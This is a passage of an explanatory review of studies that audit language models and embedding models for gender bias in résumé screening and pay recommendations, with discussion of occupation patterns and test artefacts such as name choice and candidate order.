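Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real teaching applications, which are messier and more varied than invented ones. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The published version of their work, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), concludes that models slightly favoured women. The supplemental material covers eleven models and converts the scores into hiring rates, which differed by a few percentage points. The differences were largest when an employer hired only applicants with the top score.

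The researchers then varied the test for GPT-3.5 by rewording the request, removing the interview transcripts, moving the job to a mostly White school district in West Virginia, and telling the model to follow US guidance on discrimination. Women still scored higher. The main limitation is that all the applications were for teaching, where two-thirds of the applicants were women. Mixtral 8x7B failed to return a usable score about a quarter of the time, and the failure rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for women. A screening system that discarded these failures would create a gap that does not appear in the average scores.

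Names can suggest social class or nationality as well as gender. To avoid this, *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removed the names from 300 real résumés in healthcare, finance and construction. It then used three versions of each résumé, one marked "Gender: Female", one marked "Gender: Male" and one with no gender given. Ten models scored each version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions by score. The female version ranked above the male one on average for all ten models. The difference was statistically significant in at least one industry for seven of the models, and in all three industries for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

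Comparison with the unlabelled version separates a bonus for women from a penalty for men, and both occurred. In the two most common patterns among résumés with a gap, either the female version scored above the other two, which tied, or the male version scored below the other two. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a similar comparison with nameless résumés, in which some models' scores changed when a name of either gender was added, an effect that comparing only women with men would miss. A Claude model scored a well-qualified human resources résumé higher with any name than with none, and a Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with any name. A DeepSeek model raised its score for the human resources résumé only when the name was female.

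### The evidence for a reversal since 2023

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal across generations, from a model that favoured men to models that favour women or neither gender. OpenAI's models seem to fit this account. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85, and GPT-5.4-mini had a gap close to zero. But the older generation consists of a single model, and other experiments with GPT-3.5 differ on which gender it favours.

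GPT-3.5 scored women higher in studies by An, Huang and colleagues and by Gaebler and colleagues, and also in JobFair, where it had one of the strongest preferences for women of the ten models. But JobFair cites *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), by Armstrong and colleagues, as finding that GPT-3.5 favoured men's names. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two further résumé studies of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender bias and the other none.

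Differences between versions of GPT-3.5 could explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues list a May 2023 release, JobFair used a version from November 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024. But the two studies in the salary-negotiation paper used the same version and still disagreed, so the test must also affect the results.

Different cut-offs are one plausible reason the two studies' results differ. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent of applications in the test by Gao and colleagues, so the gender gap there depends on about the weakest tenth of applications. An, Huang and colleagues applied an 80-point threshold, so their gap depends on applicants near the top third. A model could give women slightly higher scores on average and still reject more women than men among the weakest applicants. Running both tasks on one version of GPT-3.5, with the same résumés,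 would test this explanation.

Other models from 2023 also do not fit a simple reversal. Gaebler and colleagues included Claude Instant and Claude 2 in their audit and found that models generally tended to rate women higher. Llama 2 leaned towards women in the hiring experiment described next. Gao and colleagues' results are good evidence that newer models rarely favour men on their yes-or-no task, but weak evidence that older models generally did.

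### Hiring and pay

A model can favour women in one answer and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models: When ChatGPT Becomes a Hiring Manager* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) shows this with seven models from 2023 and early 2024. The paper grew out of a 2024 master's thesis. The researchers put different names on 120 real résumés from 24 fields and asked the models three separate questions: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them.

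Across all the models, women were 14.46 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to be hired than men with the same résumé. A few models contributed much of this difference. With gendered names and the basic prompt, the hiring difference was statistically significant for only two of six models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B.

The researchers also told the models to uphold "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. With that instruction, the difference became significant for five of the six models. The instruction may therefore have increased the advantage for women, at least in these older models. Gaebler and colleagues saw no such change when they referred GPT-3.5 to official guidance on discrimination, so the effect may depend on the wording.

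Five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, suggested lower pay for women than for men. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all fields combined. The largest gap in any field was 11 cents, from Mistral 7B for consulting jobs. The models answered each question without seeing their other answers, so they were not offering women less pay to offset a greater willingness to hire them. An audit would have had to test both hiring and pay to find that women had an advantage in the first and a disadvantage in the second.

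### Ranking by text similarity

The clearest results in favour of men come from text-embedding models, which search software uses to find documents relevant to a query. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested these models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content, rather than answering questions about a candidate. Texts with similar content get similar vectors.

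To rank applicants, the software converts the job description and every résumé into vectors and scales each vector to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity between the job description *d* and each résumé *r*:

sim(*r*, *d*) = **v**ᵣ · **v**_d

The dot product multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two vectors and adds the results. It is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. The software sorts the résumés by this value and passes the top of the list to a recruiter.

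The name is part of the résumé's text, so changing it moves the vector slightly. If a résumé has a similarity score of 0.7120 under the name David and 0.7115 under Claire, and the cut-off is 0.7118, only the David version reaches the recruiter. Small shifts can matter because résumés tend to have similar scores. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, résumés from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than those from the wrong one.

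A chat model is asked to judge a candidate, and its post-training may have shaped how it responds when gender is involved. The embedding models were trained mainly to place the vectors of related texts close together and those of unrelated texts far apart. Their scores measure how closely a résumé resembles a job description, which may not match the candidate's suitability for the job.

Wilson and Caliskan put names on 554 real résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the top 10 per cent for each description. They tested each of three models once per occupation. Men's names led significantly in 14 of the 27 tests and women's names in 3, with no significant difference in the other 10.

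The often-quoted figure of 11 per cent for women is the share of tests in which women's names led, not the share of women selected. A test counts as a lead for men whether the gap is large or barely significant. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), the researchers' own account for the Brookings Institution, describes Black men as "selected only 14.8% of the time" against Black women, but this figure is also the share of tests in which Black men's names led.

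The results also change direction when the researchers compare women and men of the same race. White women's names led White men's in 7 tests and trailed in 5. Black women's names led Black men's in 18 and trailed in 4. Women did better within both groups but worse overall, possibly because each comparison takes the top tenth of a different pool. White names dominated the top of the combined pool, so the overall result may depend mostly on the highest-ranked White candidates. The paper does not resolve the conflict, which makes the overall result for gender less secure than the result for Black men, whose names trailed White men's in all 27 tests.

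Other details of the documents also had large effects. When the researchers cut each résumé down to a name and job title, women's names led in six more tests. When they chose White and Black names equally common in a large body of text, the overall preference for White names became a preference for Black names. The three models are also closely related, since all derive from Mistral-7B. All three of the leads for women came from GritLM, the only one of the three models also trained to generate text. Training for generation may affect the gap, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

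### Where the results agree

The table lists the main experiments. Its figures are in different units, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, paired CVs | 22 chat models | Choose one of two | Woman chosen in 56.9% of cases |
| Rozado, Manhattan Institute | 20 chat models | Choose one of two | Women get 56.4% of good outcomes, men 51.3% of bad ones |
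| Gao and colleagues | 13 chat models | Yes or no | Ten favour women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, one favours men by 1.92, two show no gap |
| An, Huang and colleagues | 5 chat models | Score from 0 to 100 | All score women higher, GPT-3.5 by 0.45 points |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 11 chat models | Score from 1 to 5 | Women slightly higher, with hiring rates a few points apart |
| *JobFair* | 10 chat models | Score from 0 to 10 | All rank women higher, seven significantly |
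| Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo | 7 chat models | Yes or no, and pay | Women 14.46% more likely to be hired, but five models offer them less |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Rank by similarity | Men's names lead in 14 of 27 tests, women's in 3 |

When chat models decide whom to hire or how to score an application, they usually treat women the same as men or slightly better. This holds for invented and real résumés, for names and explicit labels, and for models from many developers. But the experiments are not fully independent. Two are by the same author, several use the same models, and JobFair, Wilson and Caliskan, and Gerszberg and colleagues all drew on the same public collection of résumés. Because those three studies share a source, the résumés are unlikely to explain why the embedding models favoured men when the chat models did not.

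Models do not favour women consistently, however. Two of the models that Gao and colleagues tested had no gap, the results for GPT-3.5 conflict, and most of the models that preferred to hire women also suggested paying them less. The advantage nearly disappeared in decisions about layoffs or evictions, and An, Huang and colleagues found that it was three times as large among Black applicants as among White ones.

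The claim that models favour men has less support. It rests mainly on three related embedding models, some of the tests of GPT-3.5, and salary suggestions from models that are now old. A defensible claim has to name the model, the task and the outcome, as in "Claude 3 Haiku recommended women for entry-level interviews 5.8 points more often than men". Even a claim that specific may not apply to a newer model from the same company, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.41 points on the same test.

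## Overall advantage and occupation pattern

Chat models slightly favour women on average. A model could produce this average by giving women a small advantage in every job, or by favouring women strongly as nurses and men less strongly as mechanics. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both the average gap and how the gap changes with the share of women in an occupation.

### Height and slope

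Suppose a researcher runs a name swap for many occupations and plots each one as a point. The horizontal position is the share of women in the occupation. The vertical position is the selection gap, which is positive when it favours women. The straight line that best fits the points is

*gap = h + s × (share − average share)*

The height *h* is the overall advantage. It is the value of the line at the average share of women, which equals the average gap across all occupations in the test when the line is fitted by ordinary least squares. The slope *s* measures the occupation pattern. A positive slope means women do better, relative to men, in occupations where women are more common.

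The table gives the gaps for three invented models, in percentage points.

| Share of women in the occupation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | +2 | +3 |
| 30% | −2 | +4 | +3 |
| 50% | 0 | +6 | +3 |
| 70% | +2 | +8 | +3 |
| 90% | +4 | +10 | +3 |
| Average | 0 | +6 | +3 |

Model A has no overall advantage for either gender, because its penalties for women in the male-dominated jobs cancel its premiums in the female-dominated ones. An auditor who checked only the average would find no gap, although four of the five occupations have one. Model B has the same slope, but its line is 6 points higher, so women lead in every occupation. Model C favours women equally in every job, so it has no occupation pattern.

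The correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation is exactly 1 for both A and B, since each one's points lie on a straight line. Correlation measures how closely the gap follows that share, but not the line's height or slope.

The average also depends on which occupations a test includes. Model A would seem to favour men by 2 points if the test included only the occupations in the first three rows, and women by 2 points if it included only those in the last three. Two careful studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

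Model A can do harm even though its average gap is zero, but the harm is unevenly spread within each gender. Suppose each occupation attracts 1,000 applicants, with women and men in the same proportions as in its workforce. The average gap is then 1.6 points in favour of women when weighted by the number of women applying for each job, and 1.6 points in favour of men when weighted by the number of men. On average, both women and men do better than they would under a name of the other gender, because most of them apply for jobs in which their own gender is the majority. All of the disadvantage falls on the 800 applicants out of 5,000 who apply for jobs dominated by the other gender, so a model like this would help to keep occupations segregated.

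Human employers show a similar pattern. Galos and Coppock reanalysed decades of correspondence experiments and found that being a woman lowered an applicant's chances in male-dominated occupations and raised them in female-dominated ones.

### Opposite gaps that cancel out

*Automating Inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, describes a real case much like Model A. The researchers had six language models write résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, then had models score the candidates and recommend salaries. The six were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, 2026). They produced 35,280 résumés, 60 for each combination of model and occupation.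 The prompts assigned each applicant's gender at random (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026).

Here the models' writing could differ as well as their evaluations, whereas an ordinary name swap keeps the résumé fixed. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct gender references and trained a separate program to predict which gender each résumé was for. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing between two genders.

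The models could also score a finished résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. A woman who used a model to write her résumé could therefore be disadvantaged twice, first by the résumé's wording and again when an employer's model scored it.

Overall, the gender gap in screening was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men in occupations where they made up no more than a tenth of the workforce, and higher by about the same amount where they held more than 80 per cent of the jobs. In a hiring simulation, women in occupations less than 10 per cent female were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen.

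A small difference in scores can have this effect when many applicants are close to the cut-off. Its severity depends on how many people pass. If half of the men passed, 45.2 per cent of the women would, about a tenth fewer. If 10 per cent of the men passed, 5.2 per cent of the women would, about half as many.

The gender gap averaged close to zero in screening, but not in recommended pay. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6 per cent less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap between men and women is especially wide. The older models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested also treated women worse on pay than on hiring.

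The pay result was less uniform when names replaced the explicit statement of gender. Five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

The study has an advantage over many audits because the researchers registered their plan beforehand. Elass's registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), names gender differences in the generated CVs and in screening rates as the two main outcomes. Declaring these in advance makes it harder to report only the comparisons that turned out interesting. The public part of the registration does not mention pay, so the pay result is less protected against selective reporting.

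In an early summary of the project from December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues wrote that leading models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations, and consistently suggested lower earnings for them. The published study still found lower pay for women and penalties in male-dominated jobs, but no overall screening penalty. Newer models may treat women more favourably across all occupations, while still favouring them less in male-dominated ones. A different choice of occupations could also have raised women's average result, so the two sets of results do not establish a trend.

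### Whether cancellation explains the conflicting studies

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the cancelling effects explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. He is probably right about some of them. Gaebler and colleagues tested only teaching jobs, for which two-thirds of the applicants were women. A model with no overall advantage but a positive slope would favour women in those jobs. The test could not have distinguished it from a model that favours women in every job.

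The explanation can't account for all the earlier results. In *JobFair*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o ranked women significantly higher than men in construction as well as in healthcare and finance. In Rozado's forced choices, women led in every profession once the models' results were combined. Penalties and premiums that average to zero across occupations can't give women an advantage in all of them, so these results require an overall advantage for women, however much it varies by occupation.

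Carrasco Farré also stresses that the gaps in the PNAS study are small, and that the gap in recommended pay is far smaller than the actual pay gap. But he is concerned that software can apply a small difference to thousands or even millions of applications, so he recommends auditing hiring systems one occupation at a time.

Such an audit needs far more data than a single average does. In the invented name swap described earlier, the model changed its answer for 13 per cent of résumés. At that rate, an auditor would need about 1,250 résumé pairs to measure the gap in one occupation to within 2 points either way:

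*1.96 × √(0.13 / 1,250) = 0.02*

For 98 occupations, that makes 122,500 pairs, about two and a half times as many as Gao and colleagues ran on each model. An auditor with less data could pool similar occupations, such as all those less than 10 per cent female, but this could hide differences between them.

### Instructions to be neutral or to favour women

The PNAS researchers tried several ways of reducing the gaps. When they gave the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience, the résumés for women and men became more alike, perhaps because the models had less to invent. The models were still biased when they evaluated the résumés.

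Asking the models for gender neutrality had almost no effect, but when asked to favour women they overcorrected by more than 20 per cent of the score, according to Carrasco Farré. That is over seven times the 2.7 per cent penalty in the most male-dominated occupations. Antipov reports that the scores were inflated regardless of occupation.

The second instruction raised the height of the line, but the problem was its slope. Women already had an advantage in the most female-dominated jobs, so favouring them there widened the gap. Removing the occupation pattern would require raising women's scores in some jobs and men's in others, by amounts that depend on the occupation and probably on the model. A general instruction to favour one gender can't do this. Employers who add one to a prompt may still believe they have corrected the problem, and Carrasco Farré says that, in his experience, many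 companies rely on such instructions.

### A pattern on top of an advantage for women

Rozado provides the main example of an overall advantage for women that also varies by occupation. The 22 models favoured women even in professions dominated by men, and tended to favour them more in professions where women were common. The correlation between the rate at which the models chose women and the share of women in the profession was 0.48.

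With a correlation of 0.48, a straight line based on the share of women accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation between professions (0.48² ≈ 0.23), so many professions must lie well away from the line. If the calculation covers all 70 professions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.28 to 0.64, which is enough to establish that a pattern exists.

Rozado's result and the PNAS result imply that different applicants are disadvantaged. A model like Model A penalises women who apply for mechanics' jobs and men who apply for nursing jobs. A model like Model B still slightly favours women even for mechanics' jobs, and its largest penalty falls on men who apply for nursing jobs. Asking only whether a model "follows stereotypes" would give the same answer for both.

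The two experiments also used different tasks. Rozado made the models choose between two candidates, while the PNAS study used scores and told the models each applicant's gender before having them write the résumés. Either difference could affect the overall advantage. The models differed too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Older models could also combine stereotypes with exceptions to them. In *Hire Me or Not?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models about pairs of neighbours, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 62 occupations. A model first judged each neighbour's skills and knowledge, then whether each was qualified for a job, and finally which was more qualified. The researchers looked for cases where the model called neither person qualified but picked one anyway. Their score was the rate of such picks for women minus the rate for men, so a positive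 score means the model favoured women.

| Occupation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | −0.66 | +0.20 |
| Driver | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Doctor | +0.32 | +0.38 |

GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men as mechanics (−0.62) and plumbers (−0.26), which fits an occupation pattern. But its strongest preferences for women were as politicians (+0.84) and senators (+0.82), although men hold most such posts. For GPT-4o-mini, all 17 large differences that Zhang and colleagues list favour women. The change for pilots and drivers looks like an increase in the overall advantage for women, but the lists leave out occupations with small differences, so we can't tell from them how the occupation pattern changed. The task is also artificial, since an employer would rarely ask for the better of two people whom the model had just rated unqualified.

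### Models that favour men overall

*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, found an overall advantage for men rather than women. According to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’*, the study asked mid-sized open models to choose between equally qualified women and men for 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal. It ran more than 40 million simulations, about 120 per advertisement. Most of the models favoured men, especially for higher-wage roles, and steered women towards lower-wage ones.

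The sample of advertisements is large enough that chance is an implausible explanation for a broad difference, but even millions of runs on a handful of models provide evidence about only those models. The choice format alone cannot explain why men came out ahead, since Rozado also made models choose and women came out ahead. The two studies also differ in the models tested, the use of Indian advertisements and the way the prompts described the candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that the direction of a gap may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job descriptions.

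The wage result describes a second kind of slope, with pay in place of the share of women on the horizontal axis. The two slopes are hard to separate because, in many countries, male-dominated occupations tend to pay more. A model that associates engineering with men would favour men for many well-paid jobs even if it ignored the salary in the advertisement. To measure a separate effect of pay, researchers would need to compare jobs that pay differently but have similar shares of women. (Post-training can also add a wage gradient of its own, which a later section covers.)

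The task can change the result even more when the model has no candidates to compare. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) used generative AI to invent an ideal candidate for each of 114 job advertisements, and 71 per cent of these candidates were men. Every ideal candidate for a human resources job was a woman. This extreme occupation pattern may not carry over to screening. Asking a model to describe a typical or ideal employee encourages it to use its associations with the occupation, while a screening task gives it real people's qualifications to compare.

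### Other languages and countries

Almost all the results above come from tests in English, and many compare occupations by their gender make-up in the United States. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that such results hold in other languages and countries. Its experiment uses stories and scripts rather than hiring tasks, so the evidence is indirect, but it tests how language affects both the overall gender gap and how that gap varies by occupation.

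The researchers asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually performs 22 roles (12 occupations and 10 domestic activities). People answered on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The researchers then asked eight language models the same question and had them write media content, such as a film or podcast, about a person in each role. The prompts for this content did not mention gender.

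When asked directly, the models ranked the roles in roughly the same order as the local respondents, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five models not adapted to a particular country. But they cast too many men in the content they generated. Scores there shifted towards men by 0.72 points on the four-point range (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10), and the shift was significant for six of the eight models.

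This shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when the researchers wrote prompts about people in India, Kenya or Nigeria in English. Testing these models only in English would have missed most of the problem for people who use them in their own language. Kazemi and colleagues also cite Western studies in which models over-represented women in stories on average, while the ranking of occupations remained stereotypical. Rozado's hiring test showed the same combination of overall advantage and occupation pattern.

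Instructions to reduce the models' shift towards men moved their answers in the right direction, but not reliably. Some intuitive versions overshot towards women and left the models further from the local respondents' answers. The PNAS study found a similar overshoot in English, though in that study the models had been told to favour women.

A shift towards men in stories does not imply that models would reject women's applications in Hindi or Yoruba. In the hiring test with a Japanese setting, women had an advantage in both finance and healthcare, so moving away from an American setting does not always shift the gap towards men. Settling the question would require hiring experiments in each language, preferably with the same résumés in English and the local language so that only the language changes.

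Such experiments would also need local figures for the horizontal axis. The American respondents strongly associated secretaries with women, but the Indian respondents associated them with men. The American respondents also saw hairdressing as strongly female, while the Indian respondents saw it as close to neutral. A researcher who used American shares for India would put secretaries at the wrong end of the axis, and might conclude that a model contradicted local stereotypes when it was following them.

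Official statistics do not always solve this problem. Across the 12 occupations, the survey answers correlated with labour statistics at 0.95 in the United States but at 0.42 in India. For formal jobs in India, such as doctor, teacher and engineer, the correlation was 0.89. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to informal work, where official surveys undercount women. Such errors in the share of women usually flatten the fitted line, so a weak occupation pattern in an Indian hiring test could partly reflect poor labour data.

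## Names, order and wording as sources of false gaps

The hiring experiments use different names, prompts, documents and answer formats as well as different models, so test artefacts may explain some of the disagreements between their results. An artefact could explain why most chat models favour women only if it creates gaps rather than just changing their size.

### What else a name signals

A name can suggest age, race and social class as well as gender. If a test's female names sound younger than its male ones, a model that prefers younger applicants will appear to prefer women. If the model also prefers men, the age difference can hide that preference. Adding more names doesn't help if the female ones still sound younger.

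Names that both women and men use shrink a gap. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a list of 320 first names from American voter and mortgage records. Each name had to indicate one racial or ethnic group with a probability of at least 90 per cent, but needed only a simple majority to count as male or female, so a name whose bearers are 55 per cent women would count as female. Rozado used 110 male and 110 female first names, of which only five were ambiguous (Jordan, Cameron, Alexis, Taylor and Ashley), too few to matter much.

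Names also differ in how many tokens they take up. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The tokeniser of BERT, an early language model, keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2's splits it into "N" and "ancy". Male names are more often single tokens, so an apparent gender gap could partly result from whether names are split.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, separated the two factors. They gave models multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and changed only the names. For each of 686 names, they recorded how often a model chose a wrong answer when it contained a particular word, such as "violent" or "quiet". They then tested whether a simple classifier could use these error patterns to tell two groups of names apart. If the model treated the groups alike, the classifier would be right about half the time.

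With BERT, the classifier could tell White women's names from White men's more than 80 per cent of the time when all the names were single tokens. Gender therefore mattered even when token length did not vary. Token length also mattered among names of the same race and gender. However, the classifier could not separate single-token Asian women's and men's names, and the results were weaker for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early model. The experiment shows that a model treats names differently, but not which gender would benefit in hiring.

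Newer tokenisers still split women's names into several tokens more often than men's. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 12 of them. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear gender association, 49.8 per cent of male names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 25.7 per cent of female names. After adjusting for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for male names.

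Nayeem and Rafiei compared 200 pairs of names, each with one name that the tokeniser keeps whole and one that it splits, matched on race, gender, frequency and length. Partway through their processing, three open models gave about 2.3 percentage points more probability to words suggesting competence when the name was whole. By the final output, the difference on the hiring task had reversed. A test with unmatched names might therefore show a slight advantage for women that comes from how the names are tokenised. The researchers do not claim that tokenisation causes the difference, because whole names may also have appeared in different contexts from split names in the training text.

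Names cannot be the only source of the advantage for women, however, since it also appeared in *JobFair*, which used explicit gender labels instead.

### How many names a test needs

Even a well-matched list contains names that a model happens to like or dislike. Suppose that, within each gender, the interview rate varies from name to name with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With *k* names per gender, the choice of names alone gives the measured gap a standard error of

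*2 × √(2 / k)*

The random variation in the measured gap due to the choice of names is 2.8 points with one name per gender, 1.3 points with five and 0.3 points with 100. Adding résumés does not reduce it. A study with five names per gender and 50,000 résumés could therefore report a highly significant 2-point gap that would not appear with a different set of names. McNemar's test would not detect this, because it treats every pair of résumés as independent evidence even when the same two names appear in thousands of pairs. A sound analysis includes the name as a source of random variation and checks that the result holds when each name is left out in turn.

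In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put 20 female and 20 male names on every job profile and tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Variation between names had a standard deviation of only 0.004, on a scale where 1 is the spread of the scores. Removing any one name changed the main results by at most 0.02.

Individual scores can still differ sharply. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models with Indian names and found no overall effect of the surname categories it compared. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it is not typical. But if one name had been a man's, an auditor who used only one name per gender might have reported a 23-point gender gap.

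The way a test assigns names to résumés can also create a false gap. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's follow-up tests, a scheduling rule tied certain names to certain applications. Black names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points when the prompt was reworded, but this was because the rule had put them on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points. The same mistake could happen with women's and men's names. A name swap avoids it by putting both names on every résumé.

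### Adding and removing gender cues

If the models preferred the women's names for some reason other than gender, stating the gender should make little difference. Rozado repeated the main experiment with a line reading "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male" on each CV. The models chose the woman 58.9 per cent of the time, up from 56.9 per cent without it. The increase suggests that gender itself accounts for at least part of the gap.

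In another of Rozado's experiments, one candidate in each pair had pronouns after the name ("she/her" for women, "he/him" for men) and the other had none. The models chose the candidate with pronouns 53.0 per cent of the time, and pronouns helped both women and men. A test that gave pronouns only to the women would therefore overstate their advantage, and could make a model with no gender preference appear to favour women.

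Labels can also create a false gap, even when they convey no gender. Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B". The models picked Candidate A 52.3 per cent of the time, which could have been mistaken for a preference for men. When each label stood equally often for the man and the woman, the gap disappeared in all 22 models. This check shows that the main experiment's procedure doesn't produce a gap when the models have no information about gender.

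Masking names works here because the CVs contained no other gender cues. Gaebler and colleagues found that real résumés often contain such cues, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines how subtle social and cultural markers in anonymised résumés can still bias hiring decisions.

Rozado also had the models rate each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored higher by 0.09 standard deviations. The difference was significant across all the models together, but not for any single model after correction for multiple testing. If 0.09 is relative to the spread of all scores, and the scores follow a bell curve, a woman would outscore an equally qualified man about 52.5 per cent of the time:

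*Φ(0.09 / √2) = 0.525*

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. The forced choice produced a clearly larger share, 56.9 per cent, from the same models and CVs, so the format changed the size of the gap. Neither figure is false, but an employer who asks for scores shouldn't expect a gap as large as the one from the forced choice.

### Position bias

The order of the candidates influenced these choices more than their gender did. Rozado's models picked the first candidate in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time, 13.5 points above an even split, compared with 6.9 points for gender. The preference for the first position was significant in 21 of the 22 models.

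Suppose that the two effects simply add up. The woman's chance of selection is then

*50 + 13.5 + 6.9 = 70.4 per cent when she comes first*

*50 − 13.5 + 6.9 = 43.4 per cent when she comes second*

With the same models, a researcher would report a very large preference for women if the woman were always listed first, and a preference for men if the man were. Even a model with no gender preference would choose women 63.5 per cent of the time if they always came first, so a fixed order can create a gap, hide one or reverse its direction. Listing women first in half of the prompts cancels the position effect, and the models then choose women 56.9 per cent of the time on average.

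Even when the order is balanced, position bias can hide a gender gap. A model that always picks the first candidate will choose women exactly half the time, even if its choices would favour one gender when based on the CVs. Weaker position bias can hide part of a gap. If the models in Rozado's data picked the first candidate automatically in 27 per cent of cases and showed no position bias in the rest, women's overall share of 56.9 per cent would imply that they won (56.9 − 13.5) / 73 = 59.5 per cent of the remaining choices. Researchers can reveal this problem by reporting how often the order alone decided the outcome.

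The direction of position bias also varies, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction. The four models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the second résumé in a pair and the last in a list of four. For two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the stronger résumé won less than half the time when it came first. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested instead favoured candidates at the top of a list of four, who gained 0.11 places. This gain was larger than any demographic effect in the rankings, though the data were too noisy to establish that position mattered more.

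Order may explain one of the largest gaps in favour of men. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank one woman's and one man's résumé. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, so it ranked the man first in about 89 per cent of cases. The two résumés came from different people, and the description of the method doesn't mention balancing their order. Rozado balanced the order and swapped the names, and found that the same model favoured women.

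The other rankings in the *FAIRE* paper also call for caution. GPT-4o's average ranks were 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women. If two candidates are ranked first and second, their average ranks must add up to 3, so a total of 2.65 implies ties or an error. Wen and colleagues found much smaller differences when the models scored résumés one at a time.

### Yes-or-no answers near 0 or 100 per cent

A test that shows one applicant at a time avoids position bias, but it can still miss a gap if the model says yes to nearly everyone or no to nearly everyone. Suppose that a woman's name multiplies the odds of a yes by *e*^δ. For small values of δ, the gap in approval rates is approximately

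*gap = δ × p × (1 − p)*

where *p* is the overall approval rate. With δ = 0.2, which raises the odds by 22 per cent, the gap is 5 points when the model approves half of the applicants. It falls to 3.2 points at an approval rate of 80 per cent, 1 point at 95 per cent and 0.2 points at 99 per cent. The model's preference is equally strong in all four cases.

Yes-or-no answers can hide differences in qualifications too. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they added three desirable qualifications to the original instead, the score rose to 81.2. The model shortlisted every version in every yes-or-no test. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change the answer, a slight preference for one gender is unlikely to change it either.

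A test can be insensitive even when the overall approval rate is near 50 per cent. Vohra and Ravikiran's models approved 56 per cent of job applications, and the estimates were precise enough to detect a racial gap of about half a percentage point. That precision suggests that the models gave each profile nearly the same answer under every name. There were only 12 profiles, and most may have been clear acceptances or rejections, which would leave few close decisions that a name could change.

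### Realistic company context

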